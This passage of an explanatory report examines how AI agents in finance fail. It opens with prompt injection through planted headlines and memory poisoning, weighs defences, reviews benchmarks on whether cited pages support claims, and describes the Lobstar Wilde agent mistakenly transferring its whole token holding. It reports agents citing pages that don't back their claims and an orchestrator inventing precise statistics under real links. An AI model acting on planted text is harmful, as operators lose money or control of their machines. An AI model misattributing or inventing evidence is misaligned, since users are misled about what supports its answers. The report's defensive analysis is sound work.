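Newer models still have this problem. In their study of the three 2026 models, Wang and Saxena cite tests in which instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations. Even if an attack works in only 1% of attempts, an agent that encounters such text 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of following the hidden instructions at least once.

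The harm depends on what the agent can do. Wang and Saxena inspected the published code of seven academic trading systems and found that two ran code written by the model on the operator's computer without isolating it. A planted headline could therefore cause harmful code to run on that machine. Four of the systems stored memories without checking them, so planted text could also influence later sessions. An agent that can only read public pages and return a number exposes its user to much less harm.

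### What each defence costs and misses

**Source allowlists.** An operator can restrict the agent to a list of approved websites. This keeps out anonymous blogs and most pages an attacker could set up, but also genuine news that first appears on unlisted sites. An allowlist would not have stopped the three market events, because Bloomberg, AP, CNBC and Reuters would be on almost any list. Wang and Saxena likewise expect that all four of their replayed hoaxes would pass a check of the source's name.

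A list of specific channels works better than a list of organisations. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* reported that the false AP post appeared on Twitter but never on the agency's news wire. An agent that accepted only the wire would have ignored the post. The strictest version accepts claims about a company only from that company's filings. This excludes invented takeovers and resignations, but also true news that the company has not yet announced. A filing proves only who made a statement, so this rule offers no protection against a company that lies about its accounts.

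Developers can separate page text from instructions by marking it as material to read and training the model to take instructions only from the user. They can also have a model without tools read the page and pass only labelled values, such as a company, a period and a number, to the agent that acts. This second design limits what planted text can trigger, but it requires an extra model call and loses details that don't fit the labels.

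An agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because some are needed to use the site. One version of the StressWeb sites, for example, had a notice instructing visitors to double-click some buttons. The agent has to follow such a notice but refuse a request to send data elsewhere.

Separating instructions from data does not protect an agent against false news. An invented report of a resignation contains no instruction, so the agent uses it as its user intended it to use any news. A filter that checks only the text has the same weakness, because a false report can be worded exactly like a true one.

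**Checking dates and details.** An agent can catch recycled stories by looking for the original publication date and comparing figures in the text with current ones. In the United case, checking the share price would have been enough to show that the story was old. These checks take little effort, but they won't catch a new false report with up-to-date figures.

The agent can also wait to act until the company or authority concerned has responded. In all three market events, a denial came within half an hour.

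| Event | False report | Denial reported | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, 2008 | 10:53 am | 11:16 am | 23 minutes |
| Associated Press, 2013 | 1:07 pm | 1:12 pm | About 4 minutes |
| Tariff pause, 2025 | 10:11 am | 10:33 am | 22 minutes |

These were prominent stories that many people were trying to verify. A false report about a small company could go unanswered for much longer, especially at night or over a weekend. An agent that acts on any story not denied within 30 minutes would trade on it. Requiring a confirmation is safer, but the agent may wait indefinitely because many companies don't comment on rumours.

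A trader who wants to profit from the first price move loses that opportunity by waiting for confirmation, while someone saving for retirement usually loses little. An agent can deliver its summary immediately, label the report as unconfirmed and delay only the trade.

Another option is to have several models examine the evidence before one of them acts. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks. False items changed 75% of a single agent's decisions. The rate fell to 9% when three analyst models reported to a fourth, which combined their views for the trading agent. When the analysts debated instead, the rate was 74%, because the discussion turned the false claim into an apparent consensus. The extra model calls take time, and the analysts' agreement wasn't independent confirmation because all three read the same news.

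Limits on order size and human approval can reduce the damage when all these checks fail. Wang and Saxena recommend also measuring how much genuine news a defence blocks, since one that stops every trade would score perfectly against false reports. If 10 of 1,000 alarming reports are false, a filter that stops 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones would stop nine false reports and about 50 true ones. Stopping that many true reports may be acceptable if the agent only pauses to look for confirmation, but not if it discards them.

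## What a citation shows and what it leaves open

Most browsing agents put links in their answers so that users can see where the figures came from. Naming the source of a claim, usually with a link, is called attribution. The cited page supports the claim if it states the same thing. An agent can attribute a claim to a page that doesn't support it, and the user can't tell without opening the page.

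### Five claims behind a link

Suppose an agent writes in October 2025 that the US economy added 147,000 jobs in June, and links to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 3 July announcement. A reader could take the link as proof of five claims, each stronger than the last.

| What a reader may conclude | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The page exists | The agent made up the address, or the bureau has moved the page |
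| The page is on the subject | The link opens the bureau's page on consumer prices |
| The page states the claim | The page is about June employment but gives another number |
| The page is authoritative and current | The link leads to an anonymous blog, or to a figure that the bureau has since revised |
| The claim is true | The bureau's latest estimate is itself too high or too low |

In this example the page exists, comes from the primary source, covers June employment and contains the number. But the number is out of date, because a month earlier the bureau had revised it to a loss of 13,000 jobs. A reader who opened the link would find 147,000 there and might consider the claim confirmed.

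A bad citation doesn't prove that a claim is false, either. If the agent had given the right figure but linked to the page on consumer prices, the reader couldn't have confirmed the figure from that page.

### "The answer is cited, so it can be trusted"

This argument has several unstated premises, including that every important claim has a citation. An agent may cite a source for each figure in a summary but none for the conclusion that its user acts on, for example that a share is cheap.

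The argument also holds only if the cited pages support the claims. In the experiments described below, they often did not, even when nearly all the links worked. A page that does support a claim may still be a poor source, such as an aggregator that uses a different definition.

Primary sources can also be wrong, because companies sometimes misstate their accounts and statistics offices revise their estimates. Still, for ordinary reported figures, the least risky assumption is probably that the primary source is correct.

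Finally, an answer can be wrong or incomplete even when every statement in it is correctly cited. In the question about Meta's advertising revenue, an agent that omitted the fourth quarter could link each of the other three figures to Meta's own disclosures and still answer 50.67% instead of 72.45%. An agent could also report, with a correct link, that Johnson & Johnson's adjusted earnings per share rose by 11.1% in 2023, but leave out that the GAAP figure fell.

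A citation lets somebody check an answer, which is an advantage over an answer without sources. But the user benefits only if a person or a program does the checking. Adding more links doesn't replace that check, because several pages may have copied the same original.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC measured separately how often links work, how often they lead to a page on the subject, and how often that page supports the claim. They gave 14 models a web search tool and had them write reports with links in response to 130 general research questions from two public tests.

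A program split each report into sentences, matched each sentence with its links and downloaded the linked pages. An LLM judge then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence that cited it and whether the page supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. The table shows seven of the 11 proprietary models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
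|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For each of the 11 models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The three models with openly available weights produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

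Only one of 2,159 link checks for GPT-5.4 failed, and nearly all its links led to a page on the right subject, but fewer than half of its claims had support. So a user who opens a link and glances at the headline learns very little about the claim. A newer model isn't necessarily better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost 23 points lower than Claude Opus 4.5.

The last measure, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, checks whether the cited page supports the claim. A false claim therefore passes if it is copied correctly from an unreliable page, while a true claim fails if it has the wrong link.

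Several of the marking rules probably make support look rarer than it was. The judge had to fail any claim it was unsure about. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences without a link, including some that the agent may not have meant to attribute to that page. Under this rule, a model that links every sentence has an advantage over one that puts a single link at the end of a paragraph.

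The judge also compared each sentence with one page at a time, which is a particular problem for calculated figures. Neither Meta's disclosures nor the industry report contains the figure 72.45%, so a correct sentence with links to both could fail twice. An agent should cite the inputs to a calculated figure and show the calculation.

Long documents may have caused further failures. The judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page for the relevance check, and the paper doesn't state whether the support check had the same limit. If it did, the judge would have missed almost all of an annual report.

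The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to adjust it, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. The sample may also be smaller than it seems, because the published completion rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, fit 30 questions per model but not 130. The paper has no separate results for financial questions, and the models it tested are now several generations old. It is good evidence that a working link doesn't mean the claim is supported, but a poor basis for estimating how often a current agent miscites a company's revenue.

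### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also changed the maximum number of tool calls that two of the models could make. The share of supported claims fell for both models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

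Over the same range, at least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. The paper describes the average fall in support as about 42%, but this is the average in percentage points of a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude. Relative to its starting level, support fell by 79% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Claude.

The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages in its transcript is more likely to mix up which page contained which fact. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. For example, an agent that searches for longer may write longer paragraphs and more specific claims, which are harder to support and more likely to be affected by the rule about links at the end of a passage.

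The paper gives no sample sizes for this test. Several of Claude's percentages are consistent with samples of fewer than 50 claims (61.7% is 29 out of 47, for example). With samples that small, the sampling error would be about 14 points either way, so the steep fall for GPT-5.4 is more convincing than the gradual one for Claude.

Reading more of each page may improve citations even if opening more pages does not. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, had a small model that runs on a laptop write cited summaries of research papers. When the model received the first 1,500 characters of each source instead of the first 400, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58%. The extra text often went beyond the paper's abstract, so part of the gain may come from the text's position in the paper rather than its length.

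Chaganti also compared sources that the agent had found with those that experts in the field had cited. With 1,500 characters per source, 58% of claims were supported in both cases. With a second automatic judge, the difference was small, 61% against 65%. An agent can thus support its claims about equally well from the wrong sources, so a high support score does not show that it chose the right ones.

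### What FinFIRST adds

The FinFIRST test by Wang and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers the choice of source and contains only financial questions. More than 50 finance experts wrote the questions, and fewer than a tenth of the candidate questions passed the checks. The final set has 123 tasks in Chinese and English. Of these, 62% require a calculation and about a third require several sources.

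The experts divided the tasks into 701 yes-or-no criteria. Some cover finding the right information, some cover using a suitable and current source, and the rest cover the calculation and the final answer. The atomic score is the share of all 701 criteria that an agent met, while the strict pass rate counts only complete tasks. The source-verification score is the agent's share of the points for sources.

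| Model | Atomic score | Strict pass rate | Source verification | Unsupported-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 71.54% | 88.68% | 8.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 69.11% | 89.59% | 9.89% |
| Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin | 75.89% | 52.85% | 82.45% | 10.00% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 79.60% | 56.91% | 80.77% | 11.69% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 82.31% | 61.79% | 83.36% | 13.10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 79.32% | 60.98% | 78.56% | 16.67% |
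| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.90% | 48.78% | 71.65% | 17.14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.03% | 51.22% | 73.57% | 18.06% |
| Hunyuan3 Thinking | 65.76% | 40.65% | 68.01% | 20.34% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.03% | 55.28% | 76.83% | 20.73% |
| MiniMax M3 | 63.05% | 37.40% | 62.97% | 21.05% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 78.17% | 54.47% | 77.75% | 21.25% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.45% | 59.35% | 70.70% | 21.35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 70.61% | 43.09% | 68.30% | 21.54% |
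| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.89% | 44.72% | 66.62% | 34.62% |

Kimi K3 ranked third on atomic score but eleventh on sources. It often found the right information without naming a good source. Tasks that needed several sources were also harder, with an average strict pass rate of 46.94%, compared with 58.54% for tasks that needed one.

The last column, the unsupported-correct rate, is the share of correct answers whose evidence is incomplete. Wang and colleagues could calculate it for 118 of the tasks, which had separate criteria for the answer and the evidence. An answer counts as correct if it meets all the answer criteria, and as fully supported if it also meets all the evidence criteria.

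Unsupported-correct rate = correct answers with incomplete evidence / all correct answers

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 92 correct answers, 8 of them (8.70%) with incomplete evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 78 correct answers, 27 of them (34.62%) with incomplete evidence. Across all 15 models, 201 of 1,150 correct answers (17.48%), or about one in six, had incomplete evidence. In the Meta task, an agent's answer would count as one of these if it gave 72.45% but never mentioned the industry report that contains the market total.

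Incomplete evidence is a problem even when the answer is correct. The user doesn't have the reference answer, so they can't tell a correct answer with incomplete evidence from a wrong one. They have to either trust both or spend time researching both.

The rate does not measure how often an agent is right. Ling-3.0-Flash-Fin and Claude Opus 5 have almost the same rate, but Ling gave 70 correct answers and Claude gave 91. (The researchers' own team developed Ling.) Small differences mean little because each model attempted each task once, but the large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash is unlikely to be due to chance.

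A more serious limitation is that the LLM judge was given only the agent's final answer. It did not open the cited pages, so an agent could get full marks for naming the right filing even if it took the figure from a news article. An agent would also lose marks if it read the right filing but did not name it. The judge's verdicts on the text of 50 sampled answers agreed well with those of finance experts (a score of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

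An agent could do well on the test by Onweller and colleagues and still cite badly, because they opened the cited pages but didn't ask whether these were the best sources. The same is true of the test by Wang and colleagues, who asked for the right sources but didn't check the pages.

The results also complicate the claim that more searching reduces support. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62 tool calls per task, the most of any model, and had the lowest unsupported-correct rate. Claude Opus 5 averaged 24 and had the second-lowest. Long searches evidently don't prevent a capable model from naming its sources, although this rate doesn't measure whether the pages support the claims.

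### How summarising separates a claim from its page

An agent can also read the right page and then lose the connection between a claim and its source when it summarises. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors in three open-source research systems that divide the work between several agents. One agent condenses web pages, another turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes or edits the final report. The last two work from the previous agent's text and may never see the original page.

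For each of 20 general questions, the researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent. They compared each sentence only with the material the agent had received, so the rates below leave out errors inherited from that material. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the material didn't support it or if it lacked a citation it needed.

| Stage | Nvidia AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
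| Copying passages from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Summarising one page | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising several pages together | 62.0% | | |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting the report | | 61.6% | |
| Writing or editing the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents summarised single pages well, even MS-Agent, which used the very small GPT-5 nano for this. They often made mistakes when they had to combine material from several pages. Their results varied partly because they used different models. AI-Q used a small model for its notes and GPT-5.2 for the final report, while TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout.

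The cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent did badly partly because some of its reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often cited a real source for a precise statistic it had invented.

Hirsch and colleagues attribute 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator, although it made fewer mistakes per sentence than the agent that wrote the notes. Many flawed notes never reached the report. The method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so it would not count an earlier mistake behind the same sentence. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were claims the material did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

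Some of the errors involved financial facts. One system's notes included a link and a quote from Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter about keeping most of the company's major holdings regardless of their price. The orchestrator paraphrased the statement correctly but dropped the link, so the reader could no longer check the claim easily.

Merging sources can be harder to notice. A research note stated that PwC would invest a billion dollars in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited PwC's press release. The release contains the billion-dollar figure but not the percentage, which came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article. A reader who opened the link would see the first number confirmed and might not look for the second.

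In another case, a note gave infrastructure's share of assets as 6 to 7% for large public pension investors and about 9% for public pension reserve funds. The note cited an OECD report, but the figures came from other documents. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation accurately into its own report, so comparing that report with the notes would not have revealed the wrong citation.

Summaries can also drop a qualification, such as the fact that Meta's figure includes Canadian revenue. If an agent calls 72.45% Meta's share of the US market, its links lead to the correct documents, but neither document supports the claim.

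Finally, a summary can present guidance (a company's forecast of its own results) as actual results. If an agent writes that Domo's revenue was $56.5 million, the number, company and quarter all match the forecast Domo issued in March 2021, but Domo had not yet earned the money. A program that searches the page for the number would accept the claim.

A later summary can hide an earlier error by making it vaguer. In a technical example from Hirsch and colleagues, one agent invented a detailed procedure for a cloud service, and the orchestrator reduced it to a general recommendation with the same link. This removed the invented details, which a reader could have checked. The same could happen if an agent summarized an invented growth rate of 14.2% as "strong growth".

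The study used GPT-5 mini to label sentences, and its labels matched people's for 76% of 50 sentences. The study left out tables, where financial reports put many of their figures. The exact rates may therefore not apply to financial summaries, but the same errors could occur in any system that writes its final text from summaries.

### The kind of source a claim needs

The right source depends on the claim. Zhang and colleagues labelled the criteria in *FrontierFinance* by source, so a developer can see what kind of evidence an agent's answers lack. For example, an agent that mostly misses criteria from earnings calls probably needs better access to transcripts, while one that misses criteria from filings may need a better way to search them.

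The labels also show the limits of citations. For questions about a sector, an industry or the wider economy, 32% of the criteria relied on the analyst's own professional knowledge, such as valuation work or a synthesis of the evidence, compared with 20% for screening questions. Often no single page states such a conclusion, so an agent can only cite the facts behind it and explain its reasoning. A link directly after the conclusion would suggest that someone else had published it.

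The labels describe the source a correct claim should have, which may not be the one the agent used. Wang and colleagues point out that the grading in *FrontierFinance* still focuses on the content of the final answer. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the citations are good.

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) labels the sources behind its reference answers by authority. These labels could also help users if agents displayed them next to each link.

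| Level | Sources |
|---|---|
| 1 | Company filings, official disclosures and final regulations |
| 2 | Research with a published method, and formal industry or statistical datasets |
| 3 | Reputable media and research by banks and brokers |
| 4 | Informal or unverified sources |

Xie and colleagues also record whether the sources for an answer agree, differ or offer only one independent view. On average, an answer has 3.2 web addresses but only 2.4 independent publishers, so counting the links would overstate the evidence. When no authoritative source discloses a figure, the correct answer is that it is not available, and any precise number scores zero.

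The researchers say the levels record where information came from, not how good it is. A level also doesn't show whether the page is current. For example, Johnson & Johnson's original annual report for 2022 belongs at the highest level, but its sales figure is the wrong one for measuring growth in 2023 because the company later restated it.

### What each remedy secures

Developers can add a quoted passage to each citation, save a timestamped copy of the page, or have a second model check each claim, and each method verifies something different.

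| Claim | Quoted passage | Saved copy with timestamp | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page exists | Yes, if a program finds the passage in the downloaded page | Yes, at the time of the download | Only if it opens the link |
| The page is on the subject | Usually clear from the passage | A reader can check | Yes, with some errors |
| The page states the claim | A reader can check, but context may be missing | A reader can check, even if the live page changes | Yes, with more errors |
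| The page is authoritative and current | No | Only shows which version the agent used | Only if it has rules for sources and searches for later versions |
| The claim is true | No | No | No |

Quoted passages save the reader from searching a long document. A language model can invent or alter a quotation, but an ordinary program can catch this by searching the downloaded page for the exact text. Hirsch and colleagues used such a check in their method. Copied passages were also among the most reliable material in the systems they tested, and were most likely to mislead when they lacked context. For example, "85,278" in a financial table means little without the row, the period and the note that the figures are in millions.

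The researchers tested a related change in AI-Q, replacing the notes that the orchestrator received with the original passages from the cited pages. On 50 questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and report quality stayed about the same. Simply instructing the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share to 69.6%. Each of these averages has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains are promising but could be partly due to chance.

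**Saved copies** let a reader check whether the agent misread a page, even if the company has since changed its website. They also prove that the agent downloaded the page. Zhang and colleagues found that 26.7% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not appeared in its earlier searches. Web addresses that models recalled like this failed to load much more often than those they had found by searching. An agent that cites a recalled address without opening it could send the reader to a page that never existed.

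The timestamp records when the agent downloaded the page, but readers can easily mistake it for the date of the figure. If an agent downloads the July jobs announcement in October, the copy will have an October timestamp and a figure that the bureau has already revised. For time-sensitive questions, FinFIRST records the publication date, the access date, the cutoff and the version of the evidence. An agent that saves pages should record all four, plus the observation period.

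A second model can check far more claims than a person has time for, but its individual verdicts aren't very reliable. Chaganti had two automatic judges assess the same 9,226 claims. They rated 51% and 52% of the claims as supported, but disagreed on a quarter of them. Such a check is therefore better suited to comparing two agents than to deciding whether a particular revenue figure is supported.

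A checker that makes mistakes can still improve an answer. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported, and the checker correctly judges 80% of the supported claims and 80% of the unsupported ones. It would pass 48 supported claims and 8 unsupported ones, so the unsupported share would fall from 40% to 14%. It would also reject 12 supported claims, which might include an important warning for the user.

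Chaganti observed this drawback in a separate experiment with short summaries. When the system removed claims that failed an automatic check, the share of cited claims with support rose from 44% to 69%, but the share of relevant papers that the summaries cited fell from 39% to 27%. Rewriting weak claims or giving them new citations produced similar results. These figures are for one small model and research papers, so a stronger model might lose less.

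Together, the three remedies provide good evidence that a page exists, is on the subject and states the claim. To establish that the page is also authoritative and current, an agent needs to know the primary source for each kind of figure and search for later versions, but even a page that meets all these conditions can make a false claim.

The wording of a claim determines how much evidence it needs. Johnson & Johnson's earnings release is enough to prove that the company reported adjusted earnings of $9.92 per share for 2023, but not that this is the best measure of what it earned, because the company decided which costs to leave out.

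## When a retrieved figure leads to a trade

An agent acts on information when it uses what it has read to change something outside the conversation, such as by sending an order to a broker or moving money out of a wallet. When an agent only reports a figure, the user decides what to do with it and may notice that it looks odd, but an agent that also trades can move money before anyone has looked at the figure.

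### Three kinds of error

Suppose a user owns 100 shares in a company and tells an agent to sell half of them if revenue in the latest quarter was lower than a year earlier. Revenue fell from $520 million to $500 million, so the agent should sell 50 shares.

| Error | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Finds $540 million, which is the revenue for another quarter | Keeps all 100 shares |
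| Wrong inference from a right figure | Finds $500 million and $520 million, but mixes up the years and concludes that revenue rose | Keeps all 100 shares |
| Wrong execution of a right decision | Decides to sell 50 shares, but sends an order for 100 | Sells twice as many as intended |

A wrong figure and a wrong inference can leave the user with the same unsold shares, but they need different fixes. A better source would correct the $540 million figure but would not help an agent that already had both figures and compared them the wrong way round.

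*AgenticFinBench* describes a wrong inference by an agent running Kimi K3, which was analysing the toy maker Pop Mart in September 2026. The agent had retrieved a report that the shares were down 18% for the year at HK$153.70, and a later closing price of HK$155.10. Together these imply a fall of about 17%, but the agent wrote that the shares had risen by 16.6%. If it had been told to sell after a 10% fall, it would have kept the shares despite having the right data.

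The agents in this test were generally better at retrieving and calculating data than at investment planning, with average quality scores of 90.42 and 78.88. Of the reasoning criteria they failed, 45.83% involved explaining how events affect profits or share prices, mainly because the test has so many criteria of this kind. The agents failed these only slightly more often than reasoning criteria overall (24.11% compared with 22.44%).

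None of the 230 tasks involves placing an order or moving money. Each requires an analysis, and the test makers filtered out requests for specific trade prices. One agent lost points for advising most investors to put 70 to 80% of their money in one of two precious metals funds. A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent can choose the right size for a trade or send the right order.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

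On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger on X a few hundred dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency token but sent its entire holding. The bot put the loss at about $250,000, according to Finder, a financial comparison site. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it at $441,000. These estimates are uncertain because selling that many units of a new token at once would probably have lowered its price.

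Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who developed the bot, explains the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. He had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and let it trade on its own. Strangers then created a token in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who asked for money.

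Then a technical error made the agent's session unusable, and Pash started a new one. The agent read its old conversations and resumed its habit, but it had lost track of the 52 million tokens it owned. When somebody asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth and checked its balance only afterward. It mistook the whole balance for the tokens it had just bought and sent them all.

The OECD and Finder both describe this as an agent misreading a request, but by the developer's account, the agent understood the request and decided to send about $300. It then sent some 1,500 times that amount, so this was an execution error. One could also call it a wrong inference, since the agent drew a false conclusion from a correct balance, but that conclusion concerned only how many tokens to send after the agent had decided on the dollar amount.

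A decision counts as "right" here if the agent's instructions allowed it, even if giving money to a stranger with a doubtful story is unwise. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have prevented the loss, but a better source would not have, because the balance was accurate.

The agent also had no way to get the tokens back. By contrast, an investor whose agent buys too many shares by mistake can sell them, and loses only the trading costs and any fall in the price.

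### Research is more common than execution

In finance, "using AI agents" can mean anything from summarising reports to placing orders. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms seemed to use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that professional traders expect a slower change, believing that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. They may be right, though they have an obvious interest in thinking so.

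Surveys can group AI used for research with AI used to execute trades. In 2025, 58% of fund managers told the Alternative Investment Management Association that they expected to use AI more in their investment process, up from 20% two years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. This figure measures expected use, not actual use, and a manager who wants help reading company reports counts the same as one who plans to let an agent trade.

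Private investors may let agents execute trades sooner. Realtid, a Swedish business news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Americans are building their own trading strategies with tools such as Claude. The US head of the broker Moomoo told the newspaper that agents could account for a significant share of trading on its platform by the end of 2026. The forecast includes no figure, and Moomoo benefits from more trading.

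### What brokers allow and who bears the loss

Finder compared the public disclosures of five US firms that introduced AI trading products for retail customers in 2026.

| Product | How the agent trades | Limits and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | The customer connects an outside agent | Separate account with its own money, a notification for each trade, and the option to disconnect at any time |
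| Public Agents | Agents carry out the customer's strategy within the brokerage | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi, through Composer | An AI-generated strategy follows rules the customer has set | The customer can test the rules on past data first |
| Coinbase for Agents | The agent trades from a separate sub-account | The customer limits the capital, the permitted assets and the size of each trade |
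| Coinbase Advisor | A registered adviser proposes actions | The customer approves every action |
| Webull MCP Server | The agent connects to the customer's main account | The disclosures describe no separate sub-account |

With all of these products, the customer bears the loss from a bad investment decision. Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents customers connect, and Webull accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions. Coinbase Advisor is a fiduciary, meaning it must act in its clients' interest, but its terms still make customers fully responsible for their own trading.

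The limits still affect how much a customer can lose. Someone who puts $2,000 into a separate account can lose at most $2,000 through the agent, if the account can't borrow. An agent connected to the main account could also reach the customer's other savings.

Robinhood's support staff can also compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which should expose an execution error, such as an order for 100 shares instead of 50. This is less useful for catching a wrong figure, because an agent that misreads a company's revenue can still follow its instructions.

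Customers get more protection when a licensed firm makes the decisions. The Swedish broker Avanza, for example, offers a service in which an algorithm picks shares for clients who invest at least one million kronor. According to Realtid, a licensed firm like this must assess whether the service suits its clients, handle complaints and accept responsibility to them. Swedes who build their own agents have none of these protections, and no authority supervises such agents.

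### Why investor protection does not cover a mistaken trade

The US Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) compensates customers when a brokerage firm fails and their assets go missing, so it would not cover a loss from a trade based on a wrong figure. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 for cash.

If a broker goes bankrupt and a customer's $40,000 of shares is missing, SIPC works to restore the shares. But suppose the broker is sound, and the customer's agent misreads a results announcement and puts the $40,000 into a company whose shares then fall by 30%. The customer has lost $12,000, but SIPC doesn't cover the loss because every share the agent bought is still in the account. SIPC doesn't protect against falling prices or bad advice, and Finder points out that this applies even if the customer never intended the trade.

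The customer could still try to hold the broker responsible, but US regulators have not settled how far a broker's duties extend when somebody else's AI places the order. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, expects these firms to have a framework for supervising AI tools. Its rules apply to any technology, but it did not write them with customers' own agents in mind. In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable for an agent's trade. Finder found no public reply.

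### When acting on a figure pays

When an agent trades on a threshold, an error in a retrieved figure changes the decision only if the true and false values fall on opposite sides of that threshold. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy two-year Chinese government bonds if they yield more than 1.2%. The two yields in the earlier example, 1.247% and 1.2439%, would both trigger the purchase. With a threshold of 1.245%, the agent would buy on the first figure but not the second.

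For errors that do change the decision, let p be the probability that the agent reads the figure correctly, g the gain from acting on a correct reading and l the loss from acting on a wrong one. Acting pays on average only if

p × g > (1 − p) × l

The loss can therefore be at most p / (1 − p) times the gain. The best model in *LiveSearch* answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, which gives a limit of 0.767 / 0.233, or about 3.3.

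| Probability of a correct reading | Largest acceptable loss per dollar of gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 60% | $1.50 |
| 76.7% | $3.29 |
| 90% | $9.00 |
| 99% | $99.00 |

If a correct reading earns $100 and a wrong one loses $300, an agent that reads correctly with probability p = 0.767 makes $6.80 per trade on average ($76.70 − $69.90). Trading costs of $10 per trade would turn this into a loss of $3.20. If a wrong reading loses $400 instead, the agent loses an average of $16.50 per trade even before costs.

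Rare but very large losses can outweigh everything else. An agent that normally sends $300 but mistakenly sends $450,000 once in 1,000 transfers loses an average of $450 per transfer through these mistakes, so it would not be safe to use even though it is 99.9% accurate.

### Why a test score is not the probability for a real trade

The formula needs the probability that the whole trade is right, which also depends on inference and execution. If an agent finds the right figure 76.7% of the time, draws the right conclusion from it 90% of the time and then executes correctly 99% of the time, its overall p is about 68%. The largest acceptable loss falls from 3.3 to 2.2 times the gain. (The 90% and 99% are only illustrations.)

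The score also has a sampling error of about eight points, as estimated earlier, so the acceptable loss could be between 2.2 and 5.5 times the gain. The questions were about market data that changes daily, so an agent may do better on annual revenue and worse on an obscure company's debt.

Agents often trade only on unusual figures, which are more likely than ordinary ones to be errors. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 companies, 20 of which had revenue fall by more than 20%, and sells the shares of any that appear to have had such a fall. The agent reads 95% of the figures correctly, and one in five of its misreadings looks like a large fall. It would then sell shares in about 29 companies, about 10 of them because of a misreading.

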